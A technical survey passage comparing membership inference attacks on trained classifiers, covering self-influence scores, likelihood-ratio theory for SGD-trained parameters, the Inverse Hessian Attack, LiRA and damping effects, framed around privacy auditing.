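Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, tested adaSIF on models much closer to the original ones. They trained ResNet18s on 25,000 images with the recipe of Cohen and Giryes, including cropping and flipping, and averaged their results over five networks per dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They assumed that the tester has no records of known membership, and they ranked records by how close their scores were to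 zero instead of fitting thresholds. They averaged four estimates of the iHVP, each made with four recursion steps.

The table shows the results when members and non-members came from the same distribution, as the membership game requires. The TPR columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand non-members.

| Test | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, CINIC-10 | TPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR, CINIC-10 |
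|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| adaSIF | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| LiRA | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 5.28% | 24.26% | 7.59% |

adaSIF ranks records somewhat better than the loss does, by 0.03 to 0.06 in AUC. Most of that advantage disappears in the comparison with gradient size, which requires no Hessian at all. Only on CIFAR-100 is adaSIF ahead by more than 0.01. This fits the calculation above, in which the first recursion step gives little more than the squared length of the gradient.

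At the low false-positive rate, adaSIF is practically useless for confirming membership, probably because, as with the loss test, easy images score close to zero whether or not the model trained on them.

Golbari and colleagues also report higher AUCs for adaSIF, of 0.80, 0.92 and 0.85, on a different pool of records. This pool contained 30,000 images from the training distribution, 25,000 of them members, and 50,000 images from other sources. The model tends to be less confident about the outside images, so a test can reject many of them without detecting anything about membership. The TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.01% was still no higher than 0.05%.

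### Why the results differ

The choice of measure can reconcile the original balanced accuracies with the near-zero TPRs that Golbari and colleagues found, but not with the low AUCs that Suri and colleagues found. If we treat a yes-or-no answer as a score with two values and count ties as half, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. SIF's 77.7% on the largest CIFAR-10 model therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.777, far above 0.531.

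Overfitting most plausibly explains that difference. Cohen and Giryes's experiments support this explanation, since SIF became less accurate on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. In the 2024 version, they also attacked ResNet18s trained on 25,000 images with differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on training and adds random noise. SIF's balanced accuracy fell to 52.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.8% on CIFAR-100 and 51.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The Gap attack was within 0.1 points of SIF on all three datasets, so the self-influence interval added almost nothing to the label rule.

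The results of Golbari and colleagues also suggest that overfitting contributes to the difference between the studies. On their networks, trained with the original recipe, adaSIF had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.87 on the two CIFAR datasets, not far below the original balanced accuracies of 66.2% and 89.8%. However, nobody has run an identical version of SIF on both these networks and the less overfitted models of Suri and colleagues, so the role of overfitting remains an inference.

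Fitted thresholds seem to matter less. In the experiment with ten labelled records, SIF needed very little calibration data. Golbari and colleagues came within a few points of the original results with no labelled records, although they also changed the iHVP estimate and do not say whether they kept the label rule.

No published comparison runs SIF with and without the label rule on the same network, but Suri and colleagues could not have lost much by dropping the rule. Their Purchase-100 model classified 90% of new records correctly, so even if it had classified every training record correctly, the label rule alone would have had a balanced accuracy of at most 55%. The interval also rejects many of the same records as the rule, because a misclassified record usually has a large gradient and therefore a score far from zero.

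The remaining difference is that Suri and colleagues computed the Hessian exactly, while Cohen and Giryes approximated it in one iteration. There is little sign that a more accurate inverse helps. On a more overfitted version of the Purchase-100 model, Suri and colleagues tested the squared length of the exact iHVP, which is closely related to self-influence. Its AUC was 0.591, compared with 0.589 for the loss. They did not run SIF on that model, and none of these studies compares the exact score with the one-step estimate on the same network.

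## Does the best possible membership test need the model's parameters?

SIF uses a model's parameters but has seldom detected membership much better than the loss alone. SIF might be a weak test, or the parameters might hold no information about membership beyond what the loss provides. Proofs disagree on whether the parameters hold more information because they make different assumptions about how parameters vary randomly across training runs.

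Both proofs use a likelihood ratio. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many parameters θ. Let p₁(θ) be the probability density of ending at θ when record z is in the training set, and p₀(θ) the density when it is not, with all other records the same. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test identifies more members at a given false-positive rate than a threshold on p₁(θ)/p₀(θ). *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) also starts from this ratio, but a black-box tester cannot see θ, so the method substitutes a statistic computed from the model's output. The dispute is about whether that substitution weakens the test.

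### Why the loss could be enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assume that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the density of θ is proportional to e^(−total training loss/T). The temperature T sets how much chance there is in training. Write ℓ(θ) for the loss on z. Adding z to the training set multiplies the density by e^(−ℓ(θ)/T), so

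p₁(θ) = p₀(θ)·e^(−ℓ(θ)/T)/Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by p₀(θ) removes every other record's loss:

ln(p₁(θ)/p₀(θ)) = (τ − ℓ(θ))/T, with τ = −T·ln Z.

The parameters now matter only through ℓ(θ). The threshold τ is a kind of average of the loss on the record z over models trained without z, so the best test compares the model's loss on z with what is normal for z under those models. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that white-box access adds nothing for a tester who can calculate τ.

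This does not justify using one loss threshold for every record. Estimating τ takes reference models, much as in LiRA. (The cancellation also requires the other training records to be fixed. A tester who doesn't know them has to average over the possible training sets, giving more weight to those that fit the observed parameters, so the parameters could still matter there.)

Self-influence already appears in the 2019 paper. For one of their practical tests, Sablayrolles and colleagues approximate the Boltzmann distribution by a normal distribution around the minimum. With θ₀* as the minimum without z, g as the gradient of z there and H as the summed Hessian, the log-ratio becomes

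−(θ − θ₀*)·g − ½g·H⁻¹g.

They drop the self-influence term because it shrinks like 1/n as the number of records n grows, while the other term shrinks like 1/√n. They tested the remaining score on logistic regressions that separate trucks from boats. With 400 images, half of them members, it was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the accuracies were 51.8% and 51.0%.

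This result is consistent with their theorem, although it appears to favor parameters over loss. To first order, −(θ − θ₀*)·g is the loss on z under a reference model minus the loss under the target. The test therefore calibrates the loss for each record, in line with the theorem, and a black-box tester with the same reference model could do the same.

### How stochastic gradient descent scatters parameters

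Suri and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce a Boltzmann distribution. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does, by adding carefully scaled random noise and shrinking the learning rate towards zero, but most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or its variants. At each step, SGD draws a random batch of S records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. With momentum, it also adds a fraction μ of its previous step. Because the batch gradient only approximates the full gradient, the parameters keep moving around the minimum instead of settling there.

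The size of the jitter is easy to calculate for one parameter without momentum. Let x be the distance from the minimum, c the curvature and v the variance of the batch noise. Each step turns x into (1 − ηc)x, minus η times the noise. Once the variance V of x has stopped changing, it must satisfy V = (1 − ηc)²V + η²v, and therefore

V = ηv/(c(2 − ηc)).

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derived the equivalent result for many parameters, with momentum. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, V would be about ηv/(2c) at small learning rates, so the parameters would scatter less in steep directions, as in a Boltzmann distribution.

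But batch noise is stronger in steep directions. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, found that its covariance near a minimum is roughly (2R*/S)H, where R* is the average training loss at the minimum and H is again the averaged Hessian, as it is from here on. They derived this for squared loss. The gradient of ½e² is the error e times the gradient of the prediction, so if all records have similar losses, the average squared gradient is about 2R* times the average squared gradient of the prediction, which is close to H. Substituting v = 2R*c/S gives

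V = 2ηR*/(S(2 − ηc)).

At small learning rates this is about ηR*/S, whatever the curvature. The noise is stronger in steep directions, but so is the pull back towards the minimum. These effects cancel, so the parameters scatter about equally in every direction. Larger learning rates increase the scatter along steep directions, and training diverges when ηc exceeds 2.

The cloud is round even when the learning rate is very small, so the main departure from the Boltzmann distribution comes from the shape of the batch noise. The finite learning rate, which Suri and colleagues emphasise along with the discrete steps of real training, adds a correction.

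### From two distances to the theorem

Let R₀ be the total loss on the other records divided by n, and let R₁ = R₀ + ℓ/n include z. Call their minima θ₀* and θ₁*. Suri and colleagues treat the scatter around each minimum as normal and assume that both minima have the same Hessian and the same loss R*. With momentum but no weight decay, the covariance is

Σ = (2ηR*/(S(1 − μ)))·(2I − ηH/(1 + μ))⁻¹,

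where I is the identity matrix. The logarithm of the density is −½(θ − θ*)·Σ⁻¹(θ − θ*) plus a constant. Subtracting the version without z from the version with z gives

ln(p₁/p₀) = (S(1 − μ)/(2R*))·[(‖θ − θ₀*‖² − ‖θ − θ₁*‖²)/η + ℓ/(n(1 + μ))].

At small learning rates, the test depends mainly on whether the parameters are closer to the loss minimum for the training set with the record or the one without it.

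The tester doesn't need to train a model to find either minimum. If the loss is quadratic, a single Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹, gives the displacement from the minimum. Let g₀ be the gradient of R₀ at the trained parameters, and g the gradient of z there. Then θ − θ₀* = H⁻¹g₀ and θ − θ₁* = H⁻¹(g₀ + g/n). The difference between the squared distances is

‖θ − θ₁*‖² − ‖θ − θ₀*‖² = (1/n)·[(1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖² + 2(H⁻¹g₀)·(H⁻¹g)].

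The terms in the square brackets are I₁ and I₂ without weight decay. Theorem 3.2 of Suri and colleagues adds weight decay α, a penalty on large parameters, and gives the probability that z is a member as

E[σ((S(1 − μ)/(2nR*))·(ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)/η) + ln(π/(1 − π)))].

Here π is the share of members among the candidates, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns log-odds into a probability, and E averages over possible sets of other training records. In the table, a stands for 1 − ηα/(1 + μ) and b for 2 − ηα/(1 + μ).

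| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | (a/n)·‖H⁻¹g‖² | Squared length of the record's iHVP |
| I₂ | 2a·(H⁻¹g₀)·(H⁻¹g) | Alignment of the record's iHVP with that of the other training records |
| I₃ | (αb/2n)·(H⁻¹g)·(H⁻¹H⁻¹g) | Weight-decay correction to I₁ |
| I₄ | αb·(H⁻¹g₀)·(H⁻¹H⁻¹g) | Weight-decay correction to I₂ |

With the settings that Suri and colleagues used (η = 0.01, μ = 0.9 and α = 0.0005), a and b differ from 1 and 2 by less than three parts in a million. Along a direction with curvature c, I₃ is about α/c times as large as I₁, so the corrections are negligible unless the loss surface is almost flat.

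If the parameters lie exactly at the minimum with the record included, the gradients cancel, so g₀ = −g/n and I₂ = −2I₁. The sum I₁ + I₂ is then −I₁, which raises the membership score. At the minimum without the record, g₀ is zero and the sum is +I₁, which lowers the score. I₁ alone always lowers the score, as a large self-influence does in SIF. I₂ reflects where the parameters lie relative to the rest of the training data, which SIF does not measure. The Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) uses the loss and these four terms as its score.

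How well this test can work depends on the gap between the two minima relative to the spread of the parameters. The gap is about ‖H⁻¹g‖/n, and at small learning rates the standard deviation in each direction is √(ηR*/(S(1 − μ))). With η = 0.01, μ = 0.9, batches of S = 100 records and a minimum loss of R* = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.01. If there are n = 10,000 training records and one record's iHVP has length 100, the minima for that record are also 0.01 apart. Even the best test would then rank a model trained with the record above one trained without it only 76% of the time. For an iHVP of length 10, the figure is 53%.

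### How much the loss can miss

In the same picture, the loss on z is enough for the best test when the cloud follows a Boltzmann distribution. For small displacements, the loss depends only on how far the parameters have moved along g, while the two minima are separated along H⁻¹g. If the cloud is round, the best test measures position along H⁻¹g, which the loss does not fully capture. In a Boltzmann distribution, the covariance is proportional to H⁻¹, so the best test multiplies the separation by H. The result is g, the direction along which the loss already measures position.

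For a round cloud, the separation between the two cases under a perfectly calibrated loss test equals the best possible separation times the cosine of the angle between g and H⁻¹g. If all curvatures are equal, the cosine is 1 and the loss test matches the best possible test. If a gradient instead has equal components in 101 directions, 100 with curvature 1 and one with curvature 0.01, the iHVP points mostly along the flat direction and the cosine is only about 0.2. In the earlier example, the loss test would then succeed 56% of the time, compared with 76% for the best possible test.

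This comparison gives the black-box tester only the loss on z, but the tester in the membership game can also query the model on other inputs. For a linear regression, a tester can recover every parameter exactly with as many independent queries as there are parameters. The theorem therefore undermines the claim that one record's loss is enough, but it does not show that black-box access can never be enough. Suri and colleagues say they don't know how much better the optimal white-box test is than the best black-box test, though their experiments suggest to them that the gap is "non-trivial".

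### The positive loss term

The loss has a plus sign in the theorem. By itself, this term would make a record with a higher loss more likely to be a member, which is the opposite of the rule used in every loss test.

The term arises because the cloud is stretched at finite learning rates. SGD moves further along steep directions than it would if the cloud were round, so a displacement that raises the training loss is more likely than its length alone suggests. The term corrects the distances for this. Since R₁(θ) and R₀(θ) differ by ℓ/n, the correction appears as the record's own loss.

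Suri and colleagues argue that the distances outweigh it. They suppose that the ratio between the excess training loss and half the squared distance from the minimum is some number k, which is the same with and without the record. The bracket in the theorem then becomes

(1/(1 + μ) − 2/(ηk))·ℓ.

The factor in front of ℓ is negative because k lies between the smallest and largest curvatures, and SGD is stable only if ηk is below 2(1 + μ). A low loss is therefore evidence of membership. With the paper's settings and k = 1, the factor is 0.53 − 200.

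They acknowledge that this step is "not mathematically rigorous", and the gap is important. The difference between the squared distances is of order 1/n, so if removing the record changes k by order 1/n, that change can affect the result as much as the loss does. If k did stay fixed, it would be nearly the same for every record, because it describes the position of the whole model. The score would then be little more than a rescaled loss, and the iHVPs would be pointless. The argument makes the sign less puzzling but cannot explain why the test should do better than the loss.

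### Where the assumptions fail

A quadratic loss is exact for linear regression with squared error and a local approximation for anything else. Even for linear regression with weight decay, the derivation leaves out the gradient of −αθ* that the ordinary training loss still has at the minimum of the penalised loss.

The theory also requires training to reach a stationary state, in which the cloud has stopped changing. This takes longest in flat directions. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.001, SGD without momentum needs about 100,000 steps to reduce a displacement by a factor of 2.7. Until then, the parameters reflect their random starting point, and H⁻¹ magnifies those flat directions. Many training recipes also change the learning rate, so no single η describes the whole run. Sablayrolles and colleagues, for instance, divided the learning rate by ten every 30 passes over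 ImageNet.

A stationary distribution need not be normal either. Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD can produce heavy tails, especially with small batches and learning rates near the stability limit. A test that assumes a normal distribution would then overstate the evidence in the tails, where a tester who wants a very low false-positive rate has to set the threshold.

Suri and colleagues expect the Hessian and the minimum loss to stay the same when a record is removed, provided the dataset is large and the record is not a low-probability outlier. But Dorseuil and colleagues found that, in linear regression, the most exposed records are those that have unusual features and that the model fits badly. Removing a record with a leverage of 0.5 doubles the inverse Hessian in that record's direction. The assumption is therefore least accurate for the people an auditor should worry about most.

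Even for ordinary records, the minimum of R₁ exceeds the minimum of R₀ by about ℓ/n under the definitions above. This is as large as the difference R₁(θ) − R₀(θ), which the theorem keeps as its loss term. Some effects of the shift in the minimum cancel in the likelihood ratio, but the derivation does not justify ignoring the rest.

The formula for batch noise also assumes that each record's loss is close to the average. If this held exactly, a loss test would have no differences between records to use. The assumption clearly fails for a classifier that fits most records well and a few very badly. Ziyin and colleagues say that a weaker assumption is enough. They also cite experiments in which the noise was proportional to the training loss under both squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. These results support the factor R* in the formula, but not necessarily the factor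 H.

If a model fits its training data perfectly, the theorem does not apply, because it divides by R*, which is zero. Every record's gradient is also zero at the minimum, so the batch noise vanishes and the cloud shrinks to a point. A tester who knew both minima could then identify members with certainty. But models large enough to fit all their training data usually have a connected set of equally good minima. The Hessian has no inverse along the directions within this set, and the theory does not determine which of these minima training will reach.

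Golbari and colleagues use a different theory for this case. Under certain conditions, the parameters of a network that classifies all its training records correctly approach a weighted sum of gradients from those records. Their attack, ImpMIA, takes a pool of candidates that includes all or much of the training set and finds the weights in that sum that best reconstruct the parameters. Large weights indicate members. On CINIC-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, when LiRA's reference models matched the target's training, ImpMIA caught 3.7% of members and LiRA caught 7.6%. When the tester did not know the training settings, the source of the non-members or the share of members, ImpMIA caught 5.3% and LiRA caught 2.3%. Parameters helped there mainly because they replaced knowledge the black-box tester lacked.

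### Work since 2024

Later work has not settled the dispute. Jebreel and colleagues still cite the 2019 result as a reason to study only black-box attacks. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) supports that result with a new proof for language models that the probability a model assigns to a text is a sufficient statistic for membership, meaning that nothing else about the model adds information. The proof relies on idealised asymptotic assumptions, under which the probabilities of all other texts follow the same distribution whether or not that text was in the training set. This may not hold for a network with shared parameters trained by SGD, because fitting one text can change the model's predictions for many others.

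*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a white-box likelihood ratio for a tester who sees the parameters at several points during training. The ratio compares each update with the gradient of the record under test, using the inverse covariance of the gradients in place of an inverse Hessian. Because the ratio models individual updates, the parameters do not need to have reached a stationary state. However, few testers outside the developer will have the intermediate parameters.

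Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, restate the theorem's assumptions without challenging them. IHA clearly beat the black-box attacks in only one setting, and they attribute this to IHA's knowledge of every other training record. That knowledge makes it harder to tell how much the parameters contributed.

A proof of the gap's size would have to assume that both testers have the same knowledge. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Dorseuil and colleagues approximate the error rates of the best loss-based test when records far outnumber parameters. Their tester does not know the other training records, and all the randomness comes from drawing those records. The theorem of Suri and colleagues averages over comparisons that each hold the other records fixed, and the randomness within each comparison comes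 from SGD. Subtracting one result from the other would therefore not measure how much access to the parameters helps.

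## How does the Inverse Hessian Attack separate members from non-members?

The Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) turns the theorem of Suri and colleagues into a score that a tester can compute from a single trained model. The theorem averages over every possible set of other training records. Since that is infeasible, IHA uses only the actual ones. It also drops the factor in front of the theorem's bracket, which is the same for every record tested on a given model and so does not change their ranking. What remains is

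IHA(z) = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)/η,

where ℓ is the loss on record z, μ is the momentum and η is the learning rate. A higher score is evidence of membership.

IHA relies mainly on the squared length of a record's iHVP, H⁻¹g (in I₁), and on the dot product of that iHVP with the iHVP of the other training records (in I₂). It does not use self-influence, g·H⁻¹g, which SIF uses.

### Why the sum changes sign

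If training without weight decay reaches a minimum of the loss, the other records' gradient g₀ is −g/n for a member and zero for a non-member. The sum I₁ + I₂ is therefore −I₁ for a member and +I₁ for a non-member.

This reading is derived here from the paper's definitions, and Suri and colleagues interpret the terms differently. They take a longer iHVP, or one more closely aligned with that of the other records, to suggest a higher risk. A longer iHVP does move the member and non-member scores further apart. But alignment enters the score with a minus sign, and at the minimum a member's iHVP points exactly opposite to that of the other records.

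Suppose a model estimates a mean with loss ½(w − x)² and has four training records at 0. The candidate is a fifth record, with value 5, so n = 5. We take H to be 1 whether the candidate is a member or a non-member.

| | Candidate is a member | Candidate is a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameter w | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate's gradient g | −4 | −5 |
| Other records' gradient g₀ | 0.8 | 0 |
| I₁ | 3.2 | 5 |
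| I₂ | −6.4 | 0 |
| I₁ + I₂ | −3.2 | 5 |
| Self-influence g·H⁻¹g | 16 | 25 |

With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, the IHA score is about +324 for the member and −493 for the non-member. The loss contributes only 4.2 and 6.6 to these scores, and the difference between them points slightly toward the wrong answer. IHA has a natural dividing line near zero, but self-influence is positive in both cases (16 and 25), so its values mean little unless the tester knows what is normal for this record.

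Real training does not stop exactly at the minimum. In the example, I₁ + I₂ is negative only if w is between about 0.56 and 5. If the model trained on the candidate but SGD left w at 0.4, IHA would wrongly indicate that the candidate was a non-member.

The same calculation works for many parameters. Let d be the displacement of the trained parameters from the minimum for the records the model actually trained on. If the loss is quadratic and there is no weight decay, then

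- for a member, I₁ + I₂ = 2d·(H⁻¹g) − (1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖²
- for a non-member, I₁ + I₂ = 2d·(H⁻¹g) + (1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖²

The first term depends on where SGD stopped, and the second helps distinguish members from non-members. Completing the square shows that −(I₁ + I₂) cannot exceed n‖d‖² for a non-member, however unusual the record is. A member's value has no such limit and grows with the square of the iHVP's length. Very high scores should therefore come almost entirely from members, which would let a tester identify some members with few false positives.

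The formulas also suggest why the inverse Hessian might help. SGD scatters the parameters about equally in every direction, so the leftover gradient is much noisier in steep directions than in flat ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ puts the noise in all directions on the same scale. A tester who skipped this step and only checked whether g₀ is closer to −g/n or to zero would leave the noise uneven.

### The experiments

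Suri and colleagues tested IHA on the same three datasets as SIF, using small models because they computed the Hessian exactly. For Purchase-100, they trained a network with 32 hidden units and about 22,500 parameters to sort shopping records into 100 categories. The training set had 80,000 records with 600 features each. The FashionMNIST network had six hidden units and about 4,800 parameters. For MNIST-Odd, they used a single-layer model with a squared loss because the theory's quadratic assumption was most likely to hold there.

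For each dataset, they trained 128 models, each on a random half of the records. To attack one of them, LiRA used the other 127 as reference models, about half of which were trained on the record in question. IHA used no reference models.

Adding up the other records' gradients afresh for every test would be slow, so Suri and colleagues computed the gradient of the whole training set once per model and subtracted g/n if the record was a member. This shortcut uses the record's true membership, but the result is exactly what a tester holding only the other records would get. They also computed the Hessian once from the full training set, but for a member it includes the record's own curvature, which a real tester would not know to include. With tens of thousands of records, this should hardly matter except for very unusual ones.

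| Dataset | Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | LiRA | 0.644 | 4.70% | 0.98% |
| Purchase-100 | IHA | 0.703 | 13.69% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | LiRA | 0.568 | 2.77% | 0.63% |
| MNIST-Odd | IHA | 0.542 | 2.61% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | LiRA | 0.578 | 2.98% | 0.63% |
| FashionMNIST | IHA | 0.594 | 4.06% | 0.89% |

IHA improves on LiRA most clearly on Purchase-100 at the lowest false-positive rate, where it identifies more than seven times as many members. If one record in ten were a member, about 89% of the records IHA flagged in that setting would be members, compared with 52% for LiRA. On FashionMNIST, their AUCs differ by less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.02 on each figure.

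LiRA beats the Inverse Hessian Attack on MNIST-Odd, even though the quadratic assumption should fit best there. The theorem is supposed to give the best possible test for someone who has the parameters and all the other records, so a tester who knows less should not be able to beat it. Either some other assumption must fail, or the computed score must differ too much from the theoretical one. One possible cause is the damping constant needed to invert the Hessian, which also contributed to LiRA's large lead on a four-layer network.

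### Which terms do the work

Suri and colleagues tested parts of the score on Purchase-100(S), a version of the shopping task with fewer training records and more overfitting.

| Terms used | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I₁ | 0.591 | 1.04% | 0.09% |
| I₂ | 0.704 | 2.63% | 0.70% |
| I₁ and I₂ | 0.779 | 17.61% | 16.65% |
| Loss and I₁ | 0.594 | 1.12% | 0.12% |
| Loss and I₂ | 0.686 | 1.97% | 0.48% |
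| Loss, I₁ and I₂ | 0.791 | 19.96% | 19.00% |
| All five terms | 0.791 | 20.09% | 19.09% |

The two weight-decay terms add practically nothing. Suri and colleagues suggest leaving them out, which also avoids multiplying by the inverse Hessian a second time.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, I₁ and I₂ each identify less than 1% of members, but together they identify almost 17%. The formulas above suggest why. With I₂ alone, a non-member can get a very high score if its iHVP is long and happens to point against the model's displacement d. Subtracting I₁ penalises long iHVPs and creates the ceiling on non-members' scores. It also lowers members' scores, but only by half as much as I₂ raises them.

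The ceiling may also explain why the full score identifies 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 19% at 0.1%. About a fifth of members apparently score above almost every non-member, so tightening the threshold excludes few of them. LiRA's true-positive rate on the same network falls from 9.56% to 2.79% with the same change.

Adding the loss improves the combination slightly, even with the unexpected plus sign, but makes I₂ alone worse. Every variant uses the inverse Hessian, so the experiment does not show how well a tester could do using g and g₀ without it.

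### Does IHA flag the same records as LiRA?

Suri and colleagues also compared the attacks record by record, on 500 members and 500 non-members from Purchase-100(S). With thresholds that wrongly flagged about 30% of non-members, LiRA caught 65.2% of members and IHA caught 64.0%, but they gave the same answer for only 43.6% of members. Two unrelated attacks with these success rates would agree on about 54%. The figures imply that 36% of members were caught by both attacks, 56% by exactly one, and 7% by neither, so IHA is clearly detecting a signal that LiRA does not.

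This led Suri and colleagues to suggest flagging a record only when both attacks flag it, which should produce very few false positives. Their figures imply that, at thresholds that wrongly flag about 5% of non-members, this rule would have caught 8.4% of members and flagged none of the 500 non-members. But IHA alone catches 19% of members on this network at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so using IHA alone with a stricter threshold seems better.

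### A later test on fine-tuned models

Bai and colleagues tested IHA on large image models pretrained on general photographs. In the main comparison, they retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of pathology images. They varied the number of training images per class and ran LiRA with 64 reference models. The table shows the median TPR at a false-positive rate of 1% over ten repeats.

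| Dataset | Images per class | LiRA | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 97% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 31% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 4% | 2% |
| PatchCamelyon | 256 | 10% | 3% |
| PatchCamelyon | 16,384 | 1% | 5% |
| PatchCamelyon | 65,536 | 1% | 4% |

LiRA outperforms IHA except on PatchCamelyon with a lot of training data, where IHA's lead is unsteady. At 16,384 images per class, the middle half of IHA's results spanned six percentage points, more than their median. Dorseuil and colleagues argue more generally that attacks based on influence functions inherit their prohibitive computational demands and fragile estimates.

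IHA also improves on PatchCamelyon as the dataset grows, which is strange. One record's influence on the minimum shrinks roughly like 1/n, so membership should become harder to detect, as it does for LiRA. IHA's knowledge of the other training records, which Bai and colleagues give as the explanation, cannot alone explain the improvement, because IHA has that knowledge at every dataset size. The learning rate and batch size may have contributed, since they control how far SGD scatters the parameters and Bai and colleagues tuned them separately in each repeat.

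### Knowing every other training record

The main objection to IHA is that the tester needs every training record except the one in question. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, call someone with this knowledge an informed adversary. They accept that such an adversary is unrealistic but study one because a defense that works against the best informed adversary also works against weaker ones, and because differential privacy is defined against an adversary with the same knowledge.

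If training involves no randomness, an informed adversary can also train one model with the candidate and one without it, and see which matches the target. Balle and colleagues prove that for a broad class of convex models, including linear and logistic regression, an informed adversary can recover the missing record exactly from a fully trained model, without needing a candidate. In the mean example, the gradients of the four known records add up to 4 at w = 1, so the missing record's gradient must be −4 and the record must be 5.

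IHA depends heavily on this knowledge. Suri and colleagues repeated the test on Purchase-100(S) with g₀ estimated from a random fraction of the other training records.

| Share of other records known | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.85% | 0.11% |
| 40% | 0.607 | 1.79% | 0.28% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 3.38% | 0.86% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 6.47% | 1.59% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 13.53% | 4.17% |
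| 100% | 0.791 | 20.09% | 19.09% |

The sign-change argument explains why a few missing records weaken the attack so much. The signal in g₀ is −g/n, which comes from a single record, and every unknown training record adds a term of similar size. If 2,500 of 25,000 records are unknown and their gradients are unrelated, the sum of those gradients is about 50 times as long as a typical gradient. Most of that sum lies in directions that have little to do with the record being tested, which is probably why the attack weakens instead of failing outright. The unknown records also let non-members' scores exceed their usual upper limit. When a tenth of the records are missing, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% falls from 19% to 4%.

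IHA with 90% of the records is still competitive. LiRA's AUC on this network is slightly higher, at 0.743, but it identifies only 2.79% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 20% of the records, IHA's AUC is lower than the plain loss test's 0.589.

Suri and colleagues reply that IHA is meant for auditing. They don't claim that it is a better attack for an outsider, and they say its threat model is not comparable with LiRA's. An auditor working with the developer already knows which records are members and runs the test to measure how much the model reveals about them. IHA doesn't need reference models, so the developer does not have to hold back data to train them.

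The attack might be useful in a secure research facility that holds sensitive data. Preen and Smith (2026) explain in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that before a model can leave such a facility, its owners must show that it does not disclose information about individuals. Staff may have to screen many models, which would take a lot of computation with attacks that use reference models, and they could plausibly have access to all the training data. But Preen and Smith note that IHA also takes considerable computation, and they used LiRA to measure leakage in their experiments.

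A low IHA result would not be enough to clear a model for release. Protection against an informed adversary implies protection against weaker ones only if the model is tested with the best attack the informed adversary could run. On MNIST-Odd, LiRA detected more than IHA despite using less information.

IHA's advantage could come from access to the parameters or from knowledge of the other records. To separate the two, Suri and colleagues ran the L-attack, a black-box test by Ye and colleagues that assumes the same knowledge of the other records. For each of 1,000 records, they trained 100 reference models on all the other training data and used those models' losses to judge the target model's loss. The L-attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA. They conclude that access to the parameters is the main source of IHA's advantage.

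The L-attack is a weaker control than it looks, since ordinary LiRA had a higher AUC (0.767) in the same comparison without using the full list of other records. Extra knowledge cannot make the best possible test worse, so the L-attack must fall short of the best black-box test that uses this list. Suri and colleagues also tried a leave-one-out version of LiRA that, like the L-attack, used only reference models trained without the candidate record. Its AUC was only 0.633. A fairer comparison would also include models trained on the other records plus the candidate, because LiRA gets much of its strength from having both kinds of model.

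## What does the damping term do to the score?

For their main IHA results, Suri and colleagues added a damping term, δ = 0.2, to each eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it. The results depend on this term, although it does not appear in the attack's formula. Damping makes the inverse usable, but it also changes which records get the highest scores. On one network, raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the share of members identified at a very low false-positive rate from almost zero to 12%.

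### The score as a sum over directions

The eigenvectors of the Hessian H are the principal directions of the loss valley, and each eigenvalue σ is the curvature along one of them. (Here σ is not the logistic function of the earlier theorem.) If gᵢ is the component of a record's gradient along the i-th eigenvector, the damped self-influence is

g·(H + δI)⁻¹g = Σ gᵢ²/(σᵢ + δ).

Damping hardly affects directions where σ is much larger than δ. Where σ is close to zero, the denominator is about δ, so the weight on the squared component levels off at about 1/δ instead of growing without limit.

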